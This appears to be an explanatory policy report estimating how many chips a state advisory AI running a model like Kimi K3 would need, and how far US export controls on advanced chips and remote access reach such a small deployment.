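# How much computing power an AI adviser to a state needs, and what chip export controls can do about it

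## What is a state advisory AI, and what is the argument about its computing needs?

A state advisory AI is an AI system that a head of government, ministers and their immediate staff consult on decisions of state. They might ask it to assess a rival government's intentions, draft a negotiating position or find weaknesses in a plan. An advisory deployment consists of the chips, model and software that serve these people. The chips are the part that other governments can try to withhold. The United States has imposed tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey, 2026). But an adviser to a dozen people may not need many chips, even if its developer needed an enormous number to build the underlying model. If so, export controls may do little to stop a rival state that already has a capable model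 from running such an adviser.

### What the system would do, and what governments use now

To assess a rival's intentions, an adviser would use intercepted messages, satellite pictures, speeches and past conduct to estimate what the rival's cabinet will do next. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes an extreme case in which a good enough model might approximate what ministers said behind closed doors, even though nobody spied on them or leaked. To draft a negotiating position, the adviser would work out which concession to offer first and what the other side cannot accept. To test a plan, it would play the opponent and look for the reply that would make the plan fail.

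Human staffs do all of this already, with varying success. The question is urgent because a hypothetical AI adviser could do it better than the best of them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses top human experts in strategic planning and other fields useful for taking power, possibly with access limited to a few officials or executives. The report assumes capabilities far beyond those of AI at the time, and says many researchers believe they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

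Pruet and colleagues are more guarded, listing as an open technical question what would enable AI to exceed people at devising strategy and negotiating tactics. They note that rapid advances have so far come mostly on problems with a clear right answer, as in mathematics. A negotiating position has no such answer, and a government may wait years to learn whether the advice was good. But they also report that models now forecast world events about as accurately as experts do, and forecasting is a large part of judging intentions.

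The documented uses are more modest. In the United Arab Emirates, Prime Minister Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, to analyse decisions in real time and give technical advice. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* describes something close to a state adviser. But it was published before the system took on this role, so it doesn't show how often ministers consult the system or whether they follow its advice.

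In the United States, the known use is at a lower level, among military and intelligence staffs. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, stated in February that national security agencies use Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning. The Wall Street Journal then reported that US Central Command had used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios during strikes on Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, and Fortune (2026) both repeat that report, so they do not confirm it independently.

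In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for foreign investment and economic cooperation, told journalists that AI helps prepare for international negotiations. He said one can load data into a model, ask what an agreement would look like, and then ask how to make it reflect the Russian position more fully, but that people must always check the output (ПРАЙМ, *ИИ помогает готовиться к международным переговорам, заявил Дмитриев*, 2026). According to Minval Politika's *У Путина заявили, что ИИ помогает готовиться к переговорам*, Dmitriev did not specify whether he had used Russian models this way himself.

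No one has published a comparison between the model's advice and that of a good human staff in any of these cases. A column in Business Standard (2026) expressed the common view that no serious diplomat would bet on an AI system to negotiate the end of a war.

### Weights, tokens and the two limits of a chip

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that produces these numbers, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, an article for a US military journal, make the same distinction and add an intermediate case, fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of data. They write that the first training of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs very large computing infrastructure, while fine-tuning needs much less.

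Engineers count this work in tokens and FLOP. A token is the unit of text that a model takes in or puts out, roughly three quarters of an English word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because each forward pass through the model is followed by a backward pass that calculates how to adjust the weights. So training on a given number of tokens takes about as much arithmetic as running the finished model on three times that number.

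Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens. The same amount of computation would process 90 trillion tokens for users, and a leader's office that used 100 million tokens every day would take nearly 2,500 years to use them. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the extra computation that very long documents require, as well as the developer's failed experiments and later stages of training. Still, it explains how a small office can run a model that took a vast amount of computation to train.

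Many large models use only part of their weights for any one token. Their developers divide much of the network into blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights used for a token are called active parameters, and their number determines how much arithmetic the token takes. The total number of weights determines how much memory the model needs, since the next token may need any of the other blocks. A model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes about 100 billion FLOP per token, the same as an undivided model a twentieth of the size. At one byte per parameter, however, its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, and the operator has to keep all of them in the chips' memory to answer even a single question at a reasonable pace.

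A chip's memory and its speed are therefore separate limits. Speed depends on how many operations the chip performs per second and how quickly it can move weights from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. With a single user, moving the weights is usually the slower part, and most of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. An operator with many users can process their requests together and get more answers from each transfer. A small group of leaders would use its chips less efficiently, because it needs enough of them to hold the model whether it asks one question a day or a thousand.

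Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. (Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file but may reduce quality.) Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built himself an assistant to draft speeches and summarise documents. Indiplomacy reported that it runs on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with eight gigabytes of memory, one 350th of what Kimi K3 would need. Benzinga's *Singapore Foreign Minister Builds Diplomatic Second Brain* lists Claude among the assistant's tools. The Raspberry Pi can therefore keep the notes and pass requests to Claude, which runs in data centres elsewhere.

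A government that relies on someone else's data centre gives up some secrecy. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson acknowledged in 2025 that he consulted ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. UNN reported his spokesman's assurance that no sensitive information ended up there, but an adviser on war and negotiation needs such information to be of much use. The supplier, or the supplier's government, can also cut off the service. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. A state that runs a model's weights on its own chips avoids both problems.

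### How capability reaches a rival

A rival can steal a model's weights, which are expensive to produce but are stored in a file that can be copied. It can use distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to another model and training its own model on the answers. Or it can wait for a developer to release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Theft and open release give the rival the original model, ready to run, while distillation requires it to train a new model on chips it must already have. Acquired weights are those that a state holds through theft or open release rather than its own training, so a distilled model does not count.

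How much a rival gains from openly released models depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American government test in which an attacker had to complete 32 steps on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. The test measured hacking, and a gap there may not carry over to judging what a rival cabinet will do.

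### The argument and the doubts about it

The case against relying on chip controls has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A few leaders ask few questions.
2. Answering those questions takes few chips.
3. Export controls cannot deny a state so few chips.
4. Therefore export controls cannot stop a rival with acquired weights from having the adviser.

The argument uses "few" for both the number of chips the adviser needs and the number that export controls cannot deny a state. Its conclusion follows only if the second number is at least as large as the first.

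The claim that leaders ask few questions fits what is known of their habits. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes Kristersson as asking questions like "What have others done?" Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Britain's technology secretary and AI minister do not use chatbots for ministerial business at all. But officials around those ministers do use AI tools, and *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes language models summarising ministers' briefings. Counting people may also be the wrong way to estimate computing needs, because one person with AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one, can use more tokens than a whole office typing questions. Romania's digitalisation minister, Bogdan Dumitru, has several agents that search legislation for flaws and interact with one another. Mediafax's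 *Ministrul Digitalizării are consilieri virtuali* reports that he told a television interviewer he spreads his weekly allowance of tokens across the days so as not to run out.

The answers plausibly take few chips if each one needs a roughly fixed amount of computing. But current models can use more computing on a question by reasoning at greater length, and Pruet and colleagues describe a case where the extra could make an abrupt difference. Some situations contain traps, moves that look attractive for several steps and turn bad only later. If a move turns bad at the eighth step, a planner who can see only six steps ahead will make it, while one who can see ten will avoid it and can set such traps for others. If statecraft were like that, the number of chips a state needs would depend on how many its opponent has. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest tracking "National Inference Compute",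 the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. They work at a company that sells such output, and they offer the trap as a possibility, without measurements from diplomacy to support it.

Whether controls can deny a state so few chips depends on the state, what the rules cover and how well officials enforce them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries that could not train a frontier model at the leaders' pace could still have control over inference. Their recommendations are for small and middle powers, many of which can buy chips openly. A state under embargo would have to use chips it already owns, makes or smuggles, and keep them working without the manufacturer's help.

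The conclusion applies to one model at one moment. Acquired weights do not improve on their own, and an old model may advise a leader poorly when an opponent is consulting a newer one. To keep up, the rival would have to acquire weights again or train its own model. How much this matters is also disputed. Grossman and Goldman argue that military advantage does not require the latest or most advanced model, and that it is more important to understand one's data deeply enough to build and deploy a good enough model. They regard the shortage of high-quality data in fields such as warfare as a fundamental limitation. A rival that has copied the weights still has to find that data.

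## How many chips does it take to advise a small group of leaders?

A leader's office that asks a thousand questions a day can run a very large model on roughly two servers with eight chips each. The model needs that many chips to fit in memory, but with efficient software, answering the questions would use less than one chip's computing capacity. A staff that commissions a thousand long investigations a day needs a few dozen chips if its software matches what the best AI companies use, and far more if it doesn't. Ten thousand agents working around the clock need at least about 700 chips.

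These estimates use Kimi K3 as a stand-in because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and either of those could be larger or smaller than K3. Most of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are in blocks called experts, and each token uses 16 of the 896 experts. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters, about one in 27 of the total.

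### Holding the model in memory

Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights at 4 bits each, or half a byte. At that size, 2.8 trillion weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could hold the weights with 10 gigabytes to spare.

The real file is bigger, at 1,560 gigabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Each group of 32 weights needs a shared scaling factor on top of its 4-bit numbers. Moonshot also left some parts of the network in a more precise format that takes up more space, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. *Kimi K3*, a page from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, lists these parts. The model therefore needs at least twelve H200s, and in practice sixteen, because H200s usually come in servers of eight.

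Newer chips reduce the number of servers, but not by much. Umans, a company that runs Kimi K3 for customers, explains in its blog post *Kimi K3 from day zero* that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for the model. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes, which is enough. Umans adds that a useful production system is larger than the minimum for either chip.

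The chips also need working memory. As a model reads a document or writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to compute them again for the next one. In K3, 24 of the 93 layers keep such a record. The other 69 keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. SemiAnalysis's description of the 24 layers implies that each stores 576 numbers per token, and at two bytes per number the total is

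24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token.

K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens at a time, and a text of that length would need 29 gigabytes.

Sixteen H200s have about 700 gigabytes left after loading the weights, but not all of it is necessarily available for working memory. A user who posted a deployment report on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had about 8 gigabytes of working memory on each chip after the software had loaded the weights and set aside its own reserves. That was enough for 308,608 tokens. The formula above also gives about 8 gigabytes for that many tokens, so each of the sixteen chips was evidently storing a copy of the same record. Three leaders who each gave the model a 100,000-token file would nearly have filled the available memory. An operator can make more room by dividing the record between chips, storing it less precisely or adding servers.

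A state would also want spare chips, because the model stops if any of the sixteen fails. A complete second copy brings the total to 32 H200s. A cheaper option is to keep one extra server, for 24 chips in all, and restart the model when something breaks. Starting it from cold took the user 13 minutes. Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked chips because larger groups run the model more efficiently, but that matters much less for an office of twenty people than for a company with many customers.

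### Three workloads

The number of tokens an adviser handles determines whether it needs more chips than these. Governments do not publish how many tokens their leaders use, so the three workloads here are assumptions.

In the desk workload, 20 people each ask 50 questions a day at 20,000 tokens per question, for a total of 20 million tokens a day. Each question therefore takes about 15,000 words, most of which the leader would never read, because K3 always reasons in writing before it answers.

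In the council workload, staff commission 1,000 investigations a day at 2 million tokens each, or 2 billion tokens a day. An investigation might compare several years of a rival's statements with its troop movements, draft competing explanations and look for evidence against each. At 21 tokens a second, a single agent would take more than 26 hours to write 2 million tokens, but 20 agents dividing the work would take about 80 minutes. Moonshot gives an example from astronomy, in which more than 20 agents worked at once on an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events.

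In the search workload, 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second without pause, for a total of 500,000 tokens a second, or 43 billion a day. The agents might play out thousands of versions of a negotiation to find one that ends well, though this much search may not produce better advice.

### From tokens to chips

The best public figures on how fast chips serve a large model come from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that described its own service in early 2025. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* reports that one server with eight Nvidia H800 chips generated 14,800 output tokens a second or processed 73,700 input tokens a second. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market. Each chip therefore generated 1,850 output tokens a second.

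DeepSeek's models have 37 billion active parameters and K3 has 104 billion, so each K3 token takes about 2.8 times as much arithmetic. If speed falls in proportion, a chip writes

1,850 × 37 ÷ 104 ≈ 658 tokens a second.

The desk workload averages 231 tokens a second, about a third of one chip's capacity. The council workload averages 23,100 tokens a second and needs 35 chips, and the search workload needs 760 chips.

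This estimate counts every token as output. In 24 hours, DeepSeek's service also read 608 billion input tokens while it wrote 168 billion, or about 3.6 input tokens for each output token. At the speeds above, writing would occupy 131 servers and reading another 95, so reading adds about 73 percent to the chips needed for writing. The total is about 227 servers, and DeepSeek used an average of 226.75, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other. The table applies the 73 percent increase to K3 and to a hypothetical closed model with five times K3's total and active parameters.

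| | Tokens written per day | Chips, output only | Chips, with input | Chips, with input, model five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights (H200) | – | 12 | 12 | 56 |
| Desk | 20 million | under 1 | under 1 | 3 |
| Council | 2 billion | 35 | 61 | 300 |
| Search | 43 billion | 760 | 1,300 | 6,600 |

Even with the larger model, the first row sets the number of chips needed for the desk workload. That number is 56 H200s, or seven full servers, though 20 people's questions would keep only about three of the chips busy. The other two workloads grow in direct proportion to the model's size.

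Agents can read much more than 3.6 tokens for each one they write, because every step of a task usually starts by sending the model the whole record of earlier steps. Operators avoid most of this work by caching, which means storing the intermediate results for text the model has already read. DeepSeek served 56.3 percent of its input from a cache, and Moonshot reports more than 90 percent in coding work. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a DeepSeek H800 reads 4,026 tokens a second, not counting cached ones. A fresh input token therefore takes a little under half as much chip time as an output token. If the council's agents read 20 tokens for each one they write, and 90 percent of those they read come from the cache, the council needs about 68 chips. Caching helps little with bulk reading of intercepted messages, because almost every token is new.

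Other teams have matched or beaten DeepSeek's speed with the same family of models. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100* (SGLang Team, 2025) reports that SGLang, a free program for running models, produced 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, 50% more than DeepSeek. vLLM, another free program, reached 2,200 a second per chip on H200s. The techniques are therefore public, so a government's engineers would not have to invent them.

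Huawei's AI chips could also run the council workload. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens a second for each Ascend 910C chip running DeepSeek's R1 model. Each chip handled 120 requests at once and generated 20 tokens a second for each request. Huawei took these measurements itself, on a system of 384 chips with unusually fast links between them. Scaled to K3 in the same way, these figures imply that the council workload would need 27 chips.

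### What small systems have achieved so far

The estimate of 658 tokens a second per chip assumes that a small system runs as efficiently as a large one, but so far small systems running K3 have been much slower. The Hugging Face user's sixteen H200s produced 147 tokens a second with 54 requests running at once, or about 9 per chip, a seventieth of the estimate. Over a day that adds up to 12.7 million tokens, which would not cover the desk workload. Lambda, a cloud company, did better with two servers of eight B200s each. It ran 32 requests at once, and each request took 103 milliseconds per token of its answer. That is roughly 300 tokens a second overall, or 26 million a day, which is just enough for the desk workload.

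Part of the gap comes from having few users, which is especially inefficient for a model divided into experts. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that a second request probably uses different experts from the first, so the chips have to move more weights for each additional user. Users share the work of loading an expert only when it has several tokens to process each time the chips load it. DeepSeek had enough requests for that and spread the writing of answers over groups of 144 chips, but an office of twenty people will never have enough.

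But the hardware could do much better than 147 tokens a second. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so sixteen could read the whole 1,560-gigabyte file in about 20 milliseconds, or 49 times a second. Each reading can produce one token for every request in progress, so with 54 requests, memory speed would limit output to around 2,600 tokens a second, 18 times what the user measured. The user blames the 4-bit format, which the H200 cannot process directly, so the software has to convert the weights as it runs. The software was also only days old.

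The same check suggests that 35 H200s could physically handle the council workload. At 21 tokens a second per request, about 1,100 requests would be running at any moment, and the chips would have 48 milliseconds to produce a token for each. Moving all the weights would take 9 of those milliseconds. If each request carried 100,000 tokens of working memory, reading that would take another 18 milliseconds. The weights and working memory together would fill 4.6 of the 4.9 terabytes available. If the requests were twice as long, the system would need about 55 chips, because it would run out of memory before it became too slow.

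Moonshot's prices give a rough upper limit on the number of chips the council would need. Moonshot charges $15 for a million output tokens, so the council's 2 billion would cost $30,000 a day. DeepSeek's accounts assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, or $48 a day, so $30,000 would rent 625 chips for a day. The council should need fewer than that, because Moonshot presumably does not sell at a loss and probably uses newer chips that cost more to rent. The Hugging Face user's set-up would take about 2,500 H200s, but a state with competent engineers would have no reason to run 150 copies of a slow system side by side. It could link the chips together and use the methods that SGLang and vLLM have published. The most defensible range for the council is between 35 and a few hundred chips.

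### How long a leader waits

Leaders would quickly notice how long each answer takes, which a count of tokens per day does not measure. K3 writes its reasoning one token at a time, and more chips do not help much if each token takes a fixed time. A request running alone on the user's H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second, so a 20,000-token answer would take 20 minutes. With 54 requests running, it would take two hours. Lambda's B200s would need 34 minutes with 32 requests running. An adviser this slow could help a minister prepare the evening before a negotiation but could not help much during it.

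Newer chips are much faster. In a test in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, Nvidia's GB300 system, a cabinet of 72 linked chips, wrote 318 tokens a second for each user. At that speed the same answer takes about a minute. The paper also lists each GB300's throughput as 169 times that of an H200, but that ratio is unreliable. The paper uses the same H200 throughput at all three speeds it compares, while SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* lists no result for that chip at 30 tokens a second per user or faster. SemiAnalysis also counts input tokens, most of them read from a cache, so its totals are far higher than figures for output alone.

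Serving each user faster reduces a chip's total output. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports a peak of 9,079 tokens a second per chip, again including input, and 3,976 when each user gets 50 tokens a second. The search workload assumes 50 tokens a second for each agent, whereas DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22. If output per chip fell by the same proportion, search would need about 1,700 chips for output alone instead of 760. The operator could avoid this by running 24,000 agents at 21 tokens a second, if the task can be divided into that many parts.

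Busy hours matter for the same reason. The estimates spread the work evenly over 24 hours, but leaders mostly ask questions during the day, and in a crisis they may all ask at once. If staff needed all the council's investigations finished within an eight-hour working day, the council would need 105 chips instead of 35. But much of this work can wait until night. DeepSeek instead reassigns its servers, using all of them for customers at busy times and moving some to research when demand drops.

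Agents could also raise the desk's workload above the council's. If each of the 20 people at the desk kept 50 agents running all day, each generating 50 tokens a second, the desk would generate 4.3 billion tokens a day. That is more than twice the council workload and would need about 76 chips at the estimated speed.

### Compared with training and public services

At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a year of the council workload takes

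2 × 104 billion × 2 billion × 365 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the amount assumed in the earlier example. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to run the council on K3 for 123 years. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train a larger closed model would run it for about 3,300 years.

The gap between training and serving the council is smaller in chips than in computation, though still large, because training uses chips more efficiently. A well-run training cluster gets perhaps 40 percent of its chips' peak speed. At that rate, the supposed K3 run would occupy about 6,000 H200s for three months, not counting failed experiments. Thirty-five chips serving the council would run at around 14 percent of their peak because they spend so much time moving data. In chip-days, the training run equals about 43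 years of serving the council, compared with 123 years in computation.

Public AI services are also much bigger than an adviser. On the day DeepSeek described, its service used 1,814 chips on average and wrote 8,400 times as many tokens as the desk workload and 84 times as many as the council workload. Moonshot had so many customers for K3 that it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A company with that kind of shortage could still serve a head of government, who would need only a small fraction of its capacity. The search workload is an exception because it equals about a quarter of all the output DeepSeek's users received that day.

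Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can detect large-scale AI work because it often takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of electricity. An advisory deployment needs none of these. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 1.4 kilowatts for each H200 with its supporting equipment, so two servers draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a single public charging point for electric cars can deliver. Council would draw about 50 kilowatts and search about a megawatt. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale uses of computing power, such as specialised military AI, can also pose major risks and need other remedies. A state adviser would fit that category only in the number of chips that run it, since the model itself may be among the largest in the world.

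### Will the number of chips fall or rise?

The number of chips needed to run any one model should fall. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* reports that a million tokens from the same model cost between 7 and 20 times less on Nvidia's newer GB200 system than on its H100, with the largest savings where each user gets answers fastest. A state that cannot buy newer chips would miss this improvement, but it would still benefit from better software, which anyone can download. For example, in late July 2026 a Hugging Face user could not get K3 to run on H200s with vLLM because a bug in the program filled the chips' memory. By 7 August, SemiAnalysis had tested 35 configurations of K3 on H200s with vLLM.

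The number of chips needed to run the newest model has been rising. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters at one byte each, so it fits on one server of eight H200s. Moonshot's K3 came out 19 months later with four times as many parameters, and it needs two servers even though each parameter takes half the space. Prices have risen too. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens from R1, its best model in early 2025, and Moonshot charges nearly seven times as much for K3. Some of the increase may be profit, but K3 also has 2.8 times as many active parameters as R1, which would raise the cost of running it on the same chips.

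Newer models may also use more tokens for each question. Moonshot launched K3 with its longest form of reasoning as the default. If a question took 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000, the desk workload would rise to 200 million tokens a day. At the estimated speed, about four chips could generate that many tokens, well within the sixteen that the office needs just to hold the model. With the software that the Hugging Face user ran, the same work would take more than 200 chips. A rival with good engineers could therefore let its leaders' model use ten times as many tokens per question without buying another chip, though the leaders would have to wait ten times as long for each answer.

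## What do chip export controls restrict, and do they reach a small deployment?

Sending even one H200 to China requires a US licence, so in law the controls reach an adviser that runs on two servers. The law is looser on chips that a Chinese customer rents in another country. A leader's office running Kimi K3 would need sixteen H200s, while a rule of November 2026 generally requires a licence only once a foreign data centre supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than 757 H200s can provide.

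### How the rules sort chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods and technologies that exporters may not send to certain places without a licence. In a rule issued on 7 October 2022, it added advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule, and later controls followed the pattern set by the two.

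BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP, which measures peak arithmetic speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by export lawyers, gives the formula. It takes the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, doubles it because each step is two operations, and multiplies by the number of bits in the numbers involved. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

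2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

With 16-bit numbers the chip performs half as many steps, but each counts twice as much, so the TPP is the same. A manufacturer therefore can't change a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different format.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about 30 percent of an H100's, needs a licence for export to China. Under the 2022 version of the rule, a chip this fast did not need one if its links to other chips were slow enough. Nvidia responded with the H800, which DeepSeek used for the service described earlier. In 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which covers some slower chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area.

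TPP doesn't count memory, which determines whether a small office can run a large model at all. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. Kimi K3 would fill two servers of H200s or three of H100s. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 2,400, half the limit, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, over 80 percent of the H200's speed. Twenty people asking questions would leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so they would lose little by using the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

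### Destination, owner and use

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends first on where the chips are going. BIS lists countries under a US arms embargo in Country Group D:5. The group contains China, Russia, Iran and 19 others, by National Law Review's count, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Belarus and North Korea among them. BIS treats Macau the same way and counts Hong Kong as part of China. An exporter needs a licence to send even one H200 to any of these places.

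Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, but American law still covers them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide version of this rule for advanced chips when it revised the controls in November. A dealer in Dubai therefore needs an American licence to resell an H200 to Moscow, even if neither the dealer nor the chip has ever been in the United States.

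Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips go somewhere else. After BIS stopped enforcing a later rule in 2025, some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that exporters need a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, just as they do to supply its parent. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had, until further notice.

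A third set of requirements depends on what the chips are for. According to BIS, one of them covers chips destined for a supercomputer in a D:5 country or Macau, including many chips too slow for the ordinary controls. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within a limited space. Sixteen H200s reach about one petaflop on 64-bit numbers, so an office that ran its adviser on slower chips would have a system far too small for this rule to cover.

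### H200s for China

An exporter who needs a licence may still be able to get one. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made licences easier to get for some chips. Officials used to review applications for these chips with a presumption of denial, meaning they expected to refuse. They now consider each application on its merits if it meets certain conditions.

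The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well over the limit.

BIS still presumes denial for the newer chips that would most help a Chinese company train its next model, but it has relaxed that presumption for the H200, which can already run the current one. This matters more for a state adviser than the TPP figures suggest, because the H200 can handle both the desk and the council workloads. Officials could still refuse a licence to a ministry that stated its purpose, and presumably would. But once they approve commercial quantities for Chinese companies, sixteen chips are a very small part of a shipment.

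### Renting chips in another country

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent time on them abroad. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, because no goods or software changed hands. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, estimates that rented foreign chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026.

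BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts this practice. (BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order.) An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows is providing, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted customers. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips involved. For H100s or H200s,

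12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

so the 758th chip crosses the limit. National Law Review works out the same limit for newer hardware. It takes 334 B200s, or four of Nvidia's GB300 cabinets with 72 chips each. Three such cabinets come to about 11.7 million and stay below it.

Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in what it calls linked data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single pool even if only an ordinary network connects them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as covering the access that all restricted companies receive at a data centre or linked group. On that reading, a small customer could push a data centre over the limit if a large Chinese company already rented 750 H200s there. But BIS's background section refers to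 computing power for "an entity", in the singular, which would fit a separate count for each customer.

The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also applies when a data centre's customer is based elsewhere but trains models for a restricted company or supplies models to one. A start-up in Singapore that rented a thousand H200s and sold the output of its models to a firm in Shenzhen could therefore bring the data centre under the rule.

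"Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable. Before shipping, a chip seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

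The obligation continues after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for European customers and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers needs a licence for the change of use, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already providing such a service have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale point out that BIS has not said which prohibition these licences would lift. BIS also has not defined the "significant" amount of computing that triggers the deadline, though it seems to mean the same 12 million TPP.

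BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products to online shoppers. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so an AI adviser to a state could not use it.

### Why 12 million?

BIS's general reason for the level it chose is that the rule prevents the use of chips "at a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models. BIS says these models could then support military and intelligence work, such as designing weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

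The limit makes more sense for training models than for running them. Training Kimi K3 on 757 H200s would take two years under the earlier assumptions, and the model would be well out of date by then. A smaller model would take less time, and a developer could do a good deal of fine-tuning and experimentation below the limit. But a Chinese company could not train a new leading model on rented chips while each of its suppliers stayed under the 12 million limit.

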